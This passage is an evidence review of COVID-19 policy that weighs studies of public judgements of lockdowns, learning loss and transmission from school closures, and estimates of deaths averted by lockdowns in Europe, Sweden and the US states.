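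They also did not ask what politicians should be punished for. Some of the Mexicans who wanted punishment may have thought that their government did too little, which would help explain the weak correlation in Mexico. People who wanted punishment were not necessarily unwilling to co-operate again. In Mexico, 84% said they would comply with the rules in a future pandemic, the highest share of the ten countries. Swedes, who had no lockdown, gave their country's measures the best average rating. This is consistent with stricter measures causing more resentment, but one country is weak evidence.

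### When a lockdown lasts longer than people expected

Resentment may depend on what people expected as well as on what they went through. *Compliance with COVID-19 Social-Distancing Measures in Italy* (Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues, 2020) surveyed a representative sample of 894 Italians in March 2020 about a hypothetical extension of the country's restrictions. People were less willing to keep isolating themselves if the extension was longer than they had expected, and more willing if it was shorter.

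When the researchers extended the work to three points in the pandemic, only the bad surprises had a consistent effect. Their working paper, *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures*, reports that good surprises had no impact, while the version published under the same title in 2023 describes "a lesser impact". The researchers think people treat the expected end date as a reference point and experience anything beyond it as a loss. They suggest this helps explain why Italians came into closer physical contact after the government announced extensions.

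This could matter for the complaint that a lockdown went on too long. A government that announces a two-week lockdown and then extends it four times, to ten weeks, might cause more anger than one that announces ten weeks at the start. The Italian surveys don't establish that, because they measured whether people intended to comply, not whether they later thought the lockdown excessive. The researchers also couldn't assign people their expectations, so Italians who expected a short lockdown may have been less willing to put up with a long one for other reasons.

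### Direct tests of the preparedness paradox

In a direct test, researchers would describe the same threat and mild outcome to everyone, but tell only some readers about the precaution or give them an estimate of the harm it averted. They would then ask whether the threat had been real and whether the response had been excessive. If the paradox is a common mistake, readers given this information should take the threat more seriously than the others. Experiments of exactly this kind are hard to find, so the evidence that the paradox shaped opinion about COVID-19 remains mostly indirect.

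*Can policy responses to pandemics reduce mass fear* reports a survey experiment that comes fairly close to testing how people judge precautions afterwards. It used a representative sample of 5,461 American adults to examine how fear of an infectious disease depended on the initial outbreak, the government's response and the final outcome. The outcome had a strong effect, the severity of the initial outbreak had a mild one, and the type and speed of the response made very little difference.

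This fits the first half of the paradox, in which fear fades after a good outcome and people pay little attention to what the government did. But it is reasonable to be less afraid once an outbreak has ended well. The experiment measured fear, so it doesn't show whether the same people would have called the response excessive.

Short scenarios like these have limits that a larger sample would not fix. Baron and Hershey's students knew that the operation killed 8% of patients, but no voter in 2020 had a figure like that for a lockdown. Participants don't lose a business or a year of school, and they usually give their verdict within minutes, before any politician or newspaper has tried to change their minds. Online samples can also be unusual. The Americans in the study by Herz and colleagues were younger and better educated than the country's workforce. Such experiments can reveal that people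 are prone to a mistake, but not that the mistake lasted for years or changed anyone's vote. The surveys that followed the same people through the pandemic come closer to showing that, but Sprengholz and colleagues' last one was in July 2023 and included only vaccinated Germans.

Some people may also judge the precautions harshly without making any of these mistakes. In University of Michigan's *Americans prioritized preventing lockdown harms over COVID-19 deaths*, participants had to choose between preventing COVID-19 deaths and preventing a problem linked to lockdowns. When the problem was child abuse, 75% chose to prevent it, compared with 66% for domestic violence, 55% for deaths from economic decline and 90% for all three together. Participants were told about the COVID-19 deaths as plainly as the other harms, so they weren't overlooking the benefit of a lockdown. But they accepted the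 premise that lockdowns cause such harms, and a survey can't establish how far that is true.

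## What studies of school closures found

Whether closing schools did more harm than good depends on how much learning pupils lost and how much illness the closures prevented. Researchers have measured the lost learning far better, because schools were already testing reading and maths before 2020 and later scores could be compared with earlier ones. Nobody kept a similar record of infections caught in classrooms, so researchers mostly infer them from cases in the surrounding area.

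### Separating closed schools from the pandemic

A fall in test scores after 2020 doesn't by itself show that school closures caused it. Parents lost jobs, relatives died, clubs shut, and children whose schools were open still missed weeks in quarantine. Any of these could have lowered scores even if every school had stayed open.

To isolate the effect of closures, researchers compare places that had similar experiences of the pandemic but different school policies. Suppose 60% of pupils passed a maths test in each of two neighbouring districts in 2019. By 2021 the pass rate had fallen to 55% in the district that taught in person and to 47% in the one that taught online. The researcher attributes 5 points of the online district's 13-point fall to the pandemic, which hit both districts, and the other 8 to online teaching. This works only if the online district's pass rate would also have fallen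 by 5 points with its schools open.

That assumption is doubtful in the United States, because districts chose their own policies. Jack, Halloran and colleagues (2023) found in *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores* that districts with more in-person teaching had higher pass rates to begin with, fewer Black and Hispanic pupils and more Republican voters. So they compared districts within the same commuting zone, an area where people live and work, and adjusted for unemployment and for changes in who enrolled and who took the tests.

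A district's scores may also have been falling before the pandemic. *School District and Community Factors Associated With Learning Loss* (Fahle, Kane and colleagues, 2023) accounted for this by subtracting each district's change in scores from 2016 to 2019 from its change from 2019 to 2022.

Neither method can show what would have happened if American schools had never closed, because nearly all of them closed in the spring of 2020. Comparing districts measures only the additional effect of staying remote in the 2020–21 school year. Researchers have to use data from other countries to estimate the effect of the first closure.

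### How much pupils lost

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning* (Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell, 2023) gives the broadest estimate. It combined 291 estimates from 42 studies in 15 countries and found that pupils had fallen behind by 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.17. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread.

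Pupils normally gain about 0.4 standard deviations in a school year, so the loss of 0.14 standard deviations is about 35% of a year's learning. If a school year has ten months of teaching, that is three and a half months, with a margin of error from two and a half months to a little over four.

Children fell behind early in the pandemic, and by the spring of 2022 they had neither caught up nor fallen much further behind. They lost more in maths than in reading, perhaps because parents find it easier to help with reading. Most estimates comparing richer and poorer children showed that the difference between them had grown. In the four middle-income countries with data, the typical loss was about three times as large as in rich countries.

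The estimate of three and a half months covers the effect of the whole pandemic, not of closures alone. Betthäuser and his co-authors had planned to test whether pupils lost more where schools closed for longer, but the data on closures were too crude. They excluded 19 studies whose methods were too weak, but many of the studies they kept compared only two dates and did not allow for earlier trends.

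The district studies come closer to measuring the effect of the closures. Fahle and colleagues used scores from about 7,800 districts in 41 states and expressed losses in grade levels. One grade level is roughly what a pupil learns in a year. The table compares districts with the lowest and highest shares of Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils in their state.

| Maths loss, 2019 to 2022, in grade levels | Mostly in person in 2020–21 | Almost entirely remote or part-time | Difference |
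|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with the fewest minority pupils | about 0.33 | about 0.45 | about 0.12 |
| Districts with the most minority pupils | about 0.5 | about 0.8 | about 0.3 |

Counting a school year as ten months, a year out of the classroom added a little over one month to the loss in the first group of districts and about three months in the second. Even where schools mostly stayed open, both groups lost more than those added months.

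Jack and colleagues report what looks like a much bigger effect. Across 11 states, pass rates fell by 12.8 percentage points in maths and 6.8 in English between 2019 and 2021. They estimate that teaching fully in person instead of fully online reduced the fall by 13.4 points in maths and 8.3 in English, and that part-time attendance reduced it by roughly half to two-thirds as much. But these are pass rates, and a small drop in the average score can push many pupils just below a pass mark. They also used tests from spring 2021, whereas Fahle and colleagues used tests from a year later, when nearly every pupil had been back in class for months.

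Even the larger estimate leaves much of the difference between states unexplained. Maths pass rates fell by 34.1 points in Virginia, where districts offered full in-person teaching for only 9.7% of the year, and by 3.7 points in Wyoming, where they offered it for 86.5%. Applying Jack and colleagues' estimates to the teaching each state offered accounts for only about 7 of the 30 points between them, so critics who cited these two states alone would probably overstate the effect of closures.

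Remote teaching did the most harm to children who were already behind. *The Educational Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction during the Pandemic* (Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues, 2023) found that it was a primary driver of widening gaps between richer and poorer schools and between racial groups. Where schools stayed open, those gaps widened in reading but not in maths. High-poverty schools stayed remote for longer, and their pupils also lost more learning for each week of remote teaching.

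Fahle and colleagues found little support for the common assumption that the problem was at home, where poorer children had no quiet room or decent internet connection. Within the same district, Black and white pupils lost about the same amount of learning, as did poor and better-off pupils. Broadband access didn't explain why remote teaching did more damage in some districts than in others. The cause probably lay in the schools or the wider community, though none of the eight explanations the researchers tested accounted for much of the difference.

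### Sweden, where younger pupils stayed in class

Sweden kept its primary schools open, so it is the closest thing to a test of not closing at all. Betthäuser and his co-authors included one Swedish study among their 42, and its pupils scored 0.07 standard deviations higher than before the pandemic, the best result in any of the studies.

Critics of closures often cite this finding, which shows that a country could go through a deadly first wave without its young children falling behind in reading. But the study covered only reading in the first three years of school, and losses elsewhere were smaller in reading than in maths. The review's Danish study also found no loss, although Denmark closed its schools. Scores there were 0.02 standard deviations above the earlier level.

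Older Swedish pupils' maths scores fell by about 20 points between 2018 and 2022 in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The average fall across the OECD was almost 15 points, or three-quarters of a year of learning, according to Careers News' *How did student performance in mathematics, reading and science change*. Most of these Swedish pupils had been in lower secondary school in 2020, and Sweden kept those schools open that spring. Reuters' *Mathematics, reading skills in unprecedented decline in teenagers* (2023) reported that the OECD considered closures only partly to blame for the worldwide fall. The OECD found no clear difference in trends between countries with short closures, such as Sweden and Iceland, and countries with long ones, such as Ireland and Brazil.

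This is hard to square with the claim that closures caused most of the lost learning. It doesn't refute the American findings, because countries differ in far more ways than neighbouring districts do. A crude comparison of countries could easily miss an effect of a month or two, but it would probably not miss an effect of a whole year.

### The newest scores

If school closures did lasting damage, children who were too young to experience them should now be doing better than those who were already in school when they began. The latest American results fit that prediction. *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (NCES, 2026) reports that 9-year-olds improved in both subjects between 2022 and 2025, while 13-year-olds made no progress. The average 9-year-old gained 4 points (Mahnken, 2026, *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds, More Disappointment for Teens*).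 These younger children had not been through school closures (Carrillo, 2026, *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math*), because they were about four when schools shut. The 13-year-olds were then in the early years of primary school.

But anything that harms teenagers more than young children, such as smartphones, would produce the same pattern. Maths and reading scores for 17- and 18-year-olds in their last year of school also point to a longer decline, as they continued a fall that began before the pandemic (WFAE, 2025). Results from the 2026 main national tests, for pupils aged about 9 and 13, are due in early 2027 (National Assessment Governing Board, *Assessment Schedule*, 2026).

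Kane, Reardon and their colleagues now date the start of America's "learning recession" to 2013. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds “U-Shaped Recovery”* (2026) summarizes their data on roughly 35 million pupils. Reading scores were already falling as fast each year between 2017 and 2019 as they did between 2019 and 2022. The researchers suspect that social media and the end of policies holding schools responsible for test results contributed, but say it is unclear how much either did. Maths scores, by contrast, began to recover as soon as the worst of the pandemic was over, as one would expect if the disruption had caused much of the damage.

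The newest PISA results, published by the OECD (2026) in September 2026, showed the lowest average scores in maths and reading in the test's history. Since 2015, the reading average had fallen by 28 points, about a year and a half of learning, and the maths average by 22. American pupils did worse in reading than in 2022 and about the same in maths and science, but Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) warns that problems with the American sample make those scores less certain.

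Closures probably don't explain much of the latest fall in PISA scores. Between 2022 and 2025, reading dropped by about 14 points and maths by 9, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Reading fell further in those three years, after schools had reopened, than in the previous four, which included the closures and saw a drop of 10 points. The pupils tested in 2025 had missed school too, at about the age of ten. But studies consistently find that the pandemic harmed maths more than reading, and this time reading fell more.

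### Attendance and mental health

In 2024–25, 23% of American students were chronically absent, which usually means missing at least a tenth of the school year, up from 15% before the pandemic. The Harvard Graduate School of Education reports that districts would have recovered a further 0.03 to 0.05 grade levels if attendance had returned to normal. Long closures may have led families to see attendance as optional, but parents working from home and keeping sick children home more readily could also explain the rise in absences.

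The evidence on mental health is more mixed than the public debate suggests. In early 2021, American girls aged 12 to 17 went to emergency departments after suspected suicide attempts about 50% more often than in the same weeks of 2019, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Many schools were still remote then, but the comparison can't separate the effect of closures from everything else in the girls' lives. *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide* (Hansen, Sabia and Schaller, 2022) compared counties that reopened schools at different times and found that teenage suicides rose by 12% to 18% when pupils returned to class. The researchers suspect that bullying contributed. School closures were therefore a relief to some children, but others lost friends, meals and the adults who might have noticed abuse.

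### Infections and deaths in spring 2020

The largest estimates of the benefit come from the first weeks of the pandemic and are the least reliable. In *Association Between Statewide School Closure and COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality in the US*, Auger, Shah and colleagues (2020) found that closing schools was associated with a 62% relative decline per week in new cases and a 58% decline in deaths. But every state closed its schools within about ten days in March 2020, when officials were also banning gatherings and frightened people were already staying home. The researchers acknowledged that these other changes may have caused some of the decline.

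Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues compared 41 countries in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (2021). They estimated that closing both schools and universities reduced the number of people each patient infected by 38%, with a margin of error from 16% to 54%. They couldn't separate the two effects because most countries had closed both at nearly the same time. University students travel, share housing and go to parties, so much of the reduction may have come from closing universities rather than schools.

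Studies with more closely matched comparisons tend to find that school closures had smaller effects on infections. Fukumoto, McClean and Nakagawa (2021) matched Japanese towns that closed their schools with similar towns that didn't, and found no evidence that closing reduced infections. However, Japan had few cases at the time, so there were few infections for closures to prevent.

Sweden again provides the most informative comparison, because only its upper secondary pupils moved online in March 2020. In *The effects of school closures on SARS-CoV-2 among parents and teachers*, Vlachos, Hertegård and Svaleryd (2021) compared parents whose children were in the last year before upper secondary school with otherwise very similar parents whose children were in its first year. The odds of a confirmed infection were 17% higher for parents whose child still attended school in person.

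If that figure is right, keeping schools open for young teenagers spread the virus, but closing them would have prevented only a small share of infections among parents. The figure comes from only one country, with a mild school-age wave and little testing. Nobody had these results in March 2020, so officials had to rely partly on experience with influenza, which children spread very efficiently.

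### Infections and deaths in the 2020–21 school year

By the autumn, schools were reopening at different times, which let researchers learn much more. German states set their summer holiday dates years in advance, so the order in which their pupils returned in 2020 was close to random. Isphording, Lipfert and Pestel (2021) used those dates in *Does re-opening schools contribute to the spread of SARS-CoV-2?* and found no increase in cases after schools reopened. German schools had masks, ventilation and quarantine rules, and infections were low that summer.

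*The Effects of School Reopenings on COVID-19 Hospitalizations* (Harris, Ziedan and Hassig, 2021) found that reopening American schools did not increase hospital admissions in counties with fewer than about 36 to 44 new COVID-19 admissions a week per 100,000 people. Above that level, the results were too inconsistent to show whether reopening increased admissions.

In *The association of opening K–12 schools with the spread of COVID-19 in the United States*, Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2021) found that the weekly growth rate of cases was about 5 percentage points higher in counties that opened schools fully in person than in those that stayed remote. The increase was larger where schools didn't require staff to wear masks. Counties that opened their schools also tended to have looser rules for bars and restaurants. The researchers tried to adjust for this, but the looser rules may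 still explain some of the difference.

A large survey by Lessler, Grabowski and colleagues (2021), *Household COVID-19 risk and in-person schooling*, may help explain the disagreement, because it suggests that the effect of opening a school depended heavily on the precautions it took. Adults living with a child who attended school full-time had 38% higher odds of reporting COVID-like illness, but the additional risk largely disappeared when the school took seven or more precautions, such as masks and daily symptom checks.

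Jack and colleagues note that most research suggests schools did not contribute much to the spread of COVID-19. The studies they cite date from 2020 and 2021, before the far more contagious Omicron variant, so they apply reasonably well to the long American closures but not to every later wave. Researchers have not agreed on how many deaths those closures prevented. Given the results above, the number could be close to zero in places with few infections and substantial in a bad winter.

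One estimate from a later period suggests that transmission in schools could be deadly. Researchers at Michigan State University estimated in 2025 that ending mask mandates in American schools contributed to about 22,000 deaths in 2022, roughly 9% of the country's COVID-19 deaths that year. Most of the dead would have been adults infected through a chain of transmission that passed through a school.

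People who doubt that figure point out that districts that dropped masks early also differed in vaccination and in how cautious their residents were. Earlier studies of school masks conflict. Chandra and Høeg, for example, repeated a CDC comparison of counties with more data and found that the apparent benefit of mandates disappeared. Even if the Michigan State estimate is accurate, it is hard to use as an argument for closures, because the schools it covers were open. If masks prevented that many deaths, officials could reduce the danger without sending anyone home.

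### Zweig's case against the closures, and the replies

The journalist David Zweig makes the fullest case against American policy in *An Abundance of Caution* (2025). He mainly argues that officials already had the evidence they needed to reopen schools by May 2020. Denmark reopened classrooms for its youngest pupils in mid-April, much of Europe followed within weeks, and European education ministers reported no noticeable rise in infections. Zweig argues that American officials dismissed this experience and relied on models whose assumptions about children had little data behind them. They also told schools to keep pupils six feet apart, which many schools could do only by keeping half their pupils at home.

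Zweig also blames partisanship. After President Trump demanded in July 2020 that schools reopen, many of his opponents came to see reopening as reckless. Zweig objects to calling school closures cautious, because they were certain to harm children and nobody had demonstrated their benefit.

Defenders of the closures answer that Europe reopened after lockdowns had brought infections down, whereas the virus was spreading fast across much of the United States that summer. This is a fair point about the hardest-hit places, and the hospital study by Harris and his co-authors supports it. But it is a weaker defence of what American districts did. Jack and colleagues found more in-person teaching where infection rates were higher, the opposite of what we would expect if districts had closed because of local danger. They think other, looser rules in those places explain the pattern. Either way, a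 district's politics predicted its decision, as Zweig says.

Another reply, which is correct, is that scores also fell where schools reopened early. In the districts studied by Fahle and colleagues, mostly open schools had about two-thirds to three-quarters of the loss that mostly remote schools had. Some districts had small losses despite long remote periods, and others had large losses despite mostly in-person teaching. So critics go too far when they attribute the whole fall to the 2020–21 closures. But pupils in the open districts had also been sent home in the spring of 2020, and part of their loss may come from that. The comparison therefore shows that the 2020–21 closures were not the main cause of the decline, but it can't show that closures were harmless.

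The decline in scores before 2020 is a good reason not to blame closures for the record lows in 2025. It doesn't undermine the district estimates, though, because Fahle and colleagues subtracted each district's earlier trend.

The most serious objection is that teachers and grandparents could become severely ill, even though children rarely did. In the Swedish study, lower secondary teachers, who kept working in person, were twice as likely to have a confirmed infection as upper secondary teachers, who taught online. Their partners were also at higher risk. Teachers therefore had some reason to resist returning before vaccines were available.

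However, other workers faced similar risks. In Scotland, Fenton, Gribben and colleagues (2021) found that teachers and the people they lived with were no more likely to go to hospital with COVID-19 than similar working-age adults, over a period that included months of open schools. This weakens the claim that schools were unusually dangerous workplaces, though it doesn't show that the risk was small, since the comparison group included people who worked in shops and factories throughout. The argument for closing schools to protect staff also became much weaker in the spring of 2021, when the CDC reported that nearly 80% of American teachers and school staff had received at least one vaccine dose by the end of March.

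### The closures that are hardest to defend

The case against school closures is weakest for the first ones, in March and April 2020. They did harm, but governments knew little then about how children spread the virus, and the better studies do not rule out a modest benefit. Short closures during a severe winter wave are also defensible, particularly for older teenagers, who spread the virus more like adults and are better able to learn on their own.

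Keeping primary schools remote through most of 2020–21 is much harder to justify, above all in poor districts where infections were low. By autumn 2020, officials could see that European schools had reopened safely when cases were low, and they knew of precautions that reduced the risk. The losses were largest among children who were already furthest behind, at about three additional months of maths in the districts with the most minority pupils. The clearest mistake was keeping young children out of class into the spring of 2021, after their teachers had been offered a vaccine, as many West Coast districts did.

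## What studies of lockdowns found

Estimates of the lives that lockdowns saved differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) calculated that government measures had averted 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020. *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2024) estimated that lockdowns averted between 6,000 and 23,000 deaths in all of Europe by the end of June. The two papers differ mainly over what people would have done if governments had not ordered them to stay at home.

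### Epidemic models

Flaxman and colleagues, most of them at Imperial College London, used daily deaths to estimate how fast the virus had been spreading several weeks earlier, when those who died had usually caught it. They expressed the spread as R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. They found that R had started at about 3.8 and had fallen to an average of 0.66 by early May, a reduction of 82%.

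The estimate of lives saved relied on that fall and two assumptions. The model let R change only on dates when a government introduced a measure, so every fall in R was attributed to some measure. To estimate what would have happened without any measures, the researchers kept R at its starting level until 4 May. In that scenario, people keep going to bars and shaking hands even as nearly 1 in 100 people in their country die within a few months.

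The researchers called the scenario "illustrative only" and acknowledged that the model overestimated deaths without measures, because people would have changed their behaviour anyway. They also noted that it left out patients who would have died for lack of a hospital bed, which made the estimate too low. These caveats received less attention than the number. According to *The coronavirus response*, readers had opened the paper 250,000 times by June 2020, and the Belgian state used it in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

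Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, a commentary on the paper of the same title, objected that R also falls without policy, as the virus runs out of people to infect and as people become more careful. The first reason can't explain much here, since Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only 3.2% to 4.0% of the population had caught the virus by early May. Voluntary caution is the serious problem, because R also fell below 1 in Sweden, one of the 11 countries, without a stay-at-home order. If mild rules and alarming news were enough in Sweden, some of the fall in other countries would probably have happened without a lockdown.

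### One death toll, several possible savings

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people in a large country have a virus that kills 1 in 100 people it infects, and that each of them would normally infect four others. The government orders a lockdown, and each infected person then infects an average of 0.5 others. Over five rounds of infection, which take about a month, roughly 970 more people catch the virus and 10 of them die, a number everyone agrees on.

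| What people would have done without a lockdown | People each case infects | New infections in five rounds | Deaths | Deaths the lockdown averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 4 | 1,364,000 | 13,640 | 13,630 |
| Cut their contacts by half | 2 | 62,000 | 620 | 610 |
| Cut their contacts by three-quarters | 1 | 5,000 | 50 | 40 |

If people would not have changed their behavior, the five rounds bring 4,000, 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1,024,000 infections. If they would have halved their contacts voluntarily, the rounds bring 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000. Halving contacts prevents about 95% of the deaths because the reduction compounds with every round. The estimated number of lives saved therefore falls from 13,630 to 610, even though the observed data are the same.

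Voluntary caution alone might still not have been enough. When each infected person infects two others, the epidemic doubles every round, and after another five rounds about 20,000 people would have died. The lockdown would then have saved far more than 610 lives, unless people had become more careful as deaths mounted. They probably would have, but nobody can tell from death records how much more careful or how soon.

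### The meta-analysis

The economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke tried to replace assumptions about behaviour with comparisons between places. For their meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, they accepted only studies that compared changes in deaths between places with stricter and looser rules. This excluded every epidemic model, including the one by Flaxman and colleagues. They also left out studies that dealt only with the timing of lockdowns, and studies that compared a single place with a weighted mix of others. They used 22 of the 19,646 studies their searches found.

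Herby, Jonung and Hanke count any compulsory measure as a lockdown, including mask mandates as well as orders to stay at home. Their best-known result, based on eight studies that used Oxford's Stringency Index, is that the average lockdown in the spring of 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2%. This compares the average European or American lockdown, at about 75 on the index, with a policy of official recommendations alone, which they put at 44. When the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, published a book version of the research, it described the comparison as one with less strict policies like Sweden's. The 3.2% is therefore an estimate of what orders added to advice, not of how many deaths lockdowns prevented compared with doing nothing.

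The economists also added up the separate effects of nine measures and estimated that the measures together reduced deaths by 10.7%, with a range from 0.5% to 15.8%. Stay-at-home orders reduced deaths by 2.0% and business closures by 7.5%. Limits on gatherings seemed to increase deaths by 5.9%, perhaps because people who could no longer meet in parks met indoors instead.

In an earlier version, *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns* (2022), Herby, Jonung and Hanke reported that lockdowns reduced deaths by only 0.2% and said governments should reject them as a tool against pandemics. The later figure of 3.2% is 16 times as large, though still small. One reason to be wary of either figure is that the eight studies' estimates range from a 35.3% reduction in deaths to an 11.7% increase. The average gives more weight to studies that report more precise results, and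 three of them supply about three-quarters of the weight. Without the one study that found more deaths under stricter rules, the average reduction would be 4.8%. Counting all eight studies equally gives 8.9%.

Governments also tend to tighten rules when deaths are rising, which can make strict rules look useless. The economists answer that in March 2020 governments mostly copied their neighbours. Among 37 European countries, none had recorded more than one COVID-19 death per million people on the day its Stringency Index passed 60. That is a good answer for the first lockdowns, but it draws attention to a different problem. If countries locked down at about the same time whatever the state of their own outbreaks, some did so early in their epidemic and others late, and timing may matter a great deal. As the economists themselves explain, if infections double every week, locking down a week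 earlier can more than halve the deaths. (The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also relied on a model for its estimate of the lives an earlier lockdown would have saved.)

They excluded the timing studies because the effect of a well-timed lockdown would overstate the effect of an average one, but they mistakenly left this rule out of their published plan. They also doubt that timing mattered much, since places that the virus hit early suffered badly no matter when they locked down. But the average effect of early and late lockdowns could be small even if the early ones saved many lives.

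Herby and colleagues also concede that some orders may have been needed to frighten people into being careful. A survey taken just before and after Boris Johnson announced the British lockdown found that the announcement made people more worried about the pandemic. If one country's lockdown also alarms people across the border, comparing the two countries will miss part of its effect. The meta-analysis is good evidence that strict orders didn't save millions of lives beyond what strong advice would have saved, but much weaker evidence for any particular figure, whether 3%, 10% or 20%.

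### Sweden and its neighbours

Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Norway have similar cultures and health systems and keep excellent death records, but Sweden relied mostly on recommendations while the other three imposed mandatory closures. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) compared excess deaths in the four countries after adjusting for age and sex.

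| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | Sweden | Denmark | Finland | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 75 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| 2021 | 17 | 33 | 45 | 27 |
| 2022 | 25 | 52 | 130 | 88 |
| 2020–2022 | 117 | 86 | 190 | 121 |

Supporters of lockdowns can cite 2020, when about 7,000 fewer Swedes would have died if Sweden had matched the average of its neighbours. Over three years, however, Sweden did about as well as Norway and much better than Finland, as critics can point out. Both sides quote the figures correctly, but the three-year totals are very uncertain. Sweden's could be anywhere from −6 to 240 and Norway's from 0 to 242, so they don't establish which of the two did better. *The aftermath of COVID-19*, which used a shorter baseline, also found similar totals in Sweden, Norway and Denmark and a total about twice as high in Finland.

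Sweden's death figures are evidence against both extreme views of lockdowns. The scenario of Flaxman and colleagues, in which neither governments nor people did anything, implies more than 800 deaths per 100,000 people by early May 2020. Sweden had 75 per 100,000 in the whole year. It did have rules, including limits on public gatherings and a ban on visits to the elderly, but its experience makes it very hard to believe that deaths on the scale of that scenario were the realistic alternative to a lockdown. But anyone who thinks that orders achieved almost nothing has to explain why Sweden had so many more deaths in 2020 than any of its neighbours.

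*A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* (Herby, 2026) offers the explanation that more Swedes had already caught the virus when the neighbouring countries locked down. Five teams had tried to estimate what a lockdown would have done in Sweden by building a "synthetic" Sweden, a weighted mix of countries that did lock down and whose outbreaks had followed a similar course until then. Two concluded that a lockdown would have reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 40%. But four of the five matched the countries on less than four weeks of data, very little for an outbreak that had barely begun.

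Herby tested the method by splitting Sweden into four groups of regions according to the week of their winter school holiday. Families in the group that includes Stockholm had their holiday at the end of February, when the virus was spreading unnoticed in Alpine ski resorts. None of the four groups locked down, so if the lack of a lockdown caused the deaths, the method should show a similar effect in each. It showed a substantial effect only in the Stockholm group, while the effect in the others was much smaller and had reversed by the end of the summer. Belgium had its holiday in the same week as Stockholm and suffered one of Europe's deadliest first waves despite locking down.

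This clever test makes the 40% figure doubtful, but it can't show that a lockdown would have been useless. A lockdown should save the most lives where the virus is already spreading fast, which is where Herby found an effect. Herby accepts that a lockdown might have reduced deaths around Stockholm, a large concession because most of Sweden's excess deaths that spring were in that area.

### American states after the first wave

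Ruhm (2024), in *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths*, started the analysis in July 2020 to keep early outbreaks from distorting the comparison between states. By the end of May, four north-eastern states with 12% of the American population had half of the country's COVID-19 deaths, largely because the virus reached them first. These states later kept fairly strict rules, so including the early months would make strict states look worse for reasons unrelated to their policies.

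Ruhm scored each state on its closures, stay-at-home orders, mask rules and vaccine mandates, and deducted points if it had banned mandates. He then estimated how many people would have died between July 2020 and June 2022 if every state had copied the ten strictest or the ten loosest. The loose rules would have led to between 271,000 and 447,000 more deaths than the strict ones. The range comes from two ways of adjusting for strict states' lower death rates before the pandemic. The actual number of excess deaths in that period was 1.18 million.

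Defenders of lockdowns can easily misuse this result, because vaccines and masks probably saved most of the lives in Ruhm's estimate. When Ruhm looked at the measures one at a time, states with mask rules and vaccine mandates had fewer deaths, but limits on activity, such as stay-at-home orders and closures, were largely unrelated to deaths. States had dropped nearly all of those limits by June 2021, yet the gap in deaths between strict and loose states was larger in the year after that than in the year before.

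Even that conclusion is uncertain, because Ruhm had only 51 data points (the states and Washington, D.C.) and couldn't adjust for much else. Many people in strict states would have got vaccinated and worn masks without a mandate. The limits on activity may also have worked better than they appear to, because states were more likely to impose them when infections were rising. But Mader and Rüttenauer (2022) came to a similar conclusion in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*. Herby reports that they studied 169 countries from July 2020 to September 2021 and found no substantial and consistent effect of any single measure on deaths.

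### The Royal Society's review

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reached a much more favourable verdict. It announced its review of the evidence in *Packages of non-pharmaceutical interventions with complementary effects unequivocally reduced COVID-19 infections* (2023), judging that packages of measures had been "unequivocally effective" at reducing the spread of the virus. Six groups of researchers had reviewed studies of masks, distancing and lockdowns, testing and tracing, border controls, changes to buildings such as better ventilation, and public communication.

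The full report, *COVID-19*, explains why so little of this evidence comes from controlled trials. Governments felt they had to act at once, they usually introduced several measures together across a whole country, and researchers had no ready-made plans for testing such measures. The report therefore relies on observational studies and the examples of Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea, which used strict packages of measures and kept infections very low for about the first 18 months. When large waves later arrived, most fully vaccinated people came to little harm.

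Herby objects that the Royal Society looked at everything people did in response to the virus without separating legal orders from voluntary caution. That is fair, and it explains how both reviews can be right. The Royal Society asked whether the virus spreads less when people keep apart, wear masks and isolate. Herby, Jonung and Hanke agree that keeping apart works, but they asked how many deaths legal orders prevented beyond those that voluntary caution would have prevented. A minister choosing between a lockdown and doing nothing needs the Royal Society's answer, while one choosing between a lockdown and strong advice, as Sweden's government was, needs an answer to the economists' question. Neither review compared the lives saved with the economic and social costs, though the title of the economists' paper suggests otherwise.

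### The first weeks and the later months

Someone can reasonably defend the lockdowns of March 2020 and still condemn the ones that went on for months. In the first weeks infections were growing very quickly, so a short delay could lead to many more deaths. Doctors had little experience of severe COVID-19 and few treatments, so a patient who caught it in June had a better chance of surviving than one who caught it in March. Nobody could know how far people would cut their contacts on their own. A few weeks of closure also do less damage than many months, because most businesses and families have some savings.

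Most of those arguments weaken with time. By the summer of 2020 people knew how to protect themselves, tests were easier to get, and hospitals had learned from the first wave. A lockdown could still postpone infections, but that saves lives only if better treatment or prevention is coming or if hospitals would otherwise be full.

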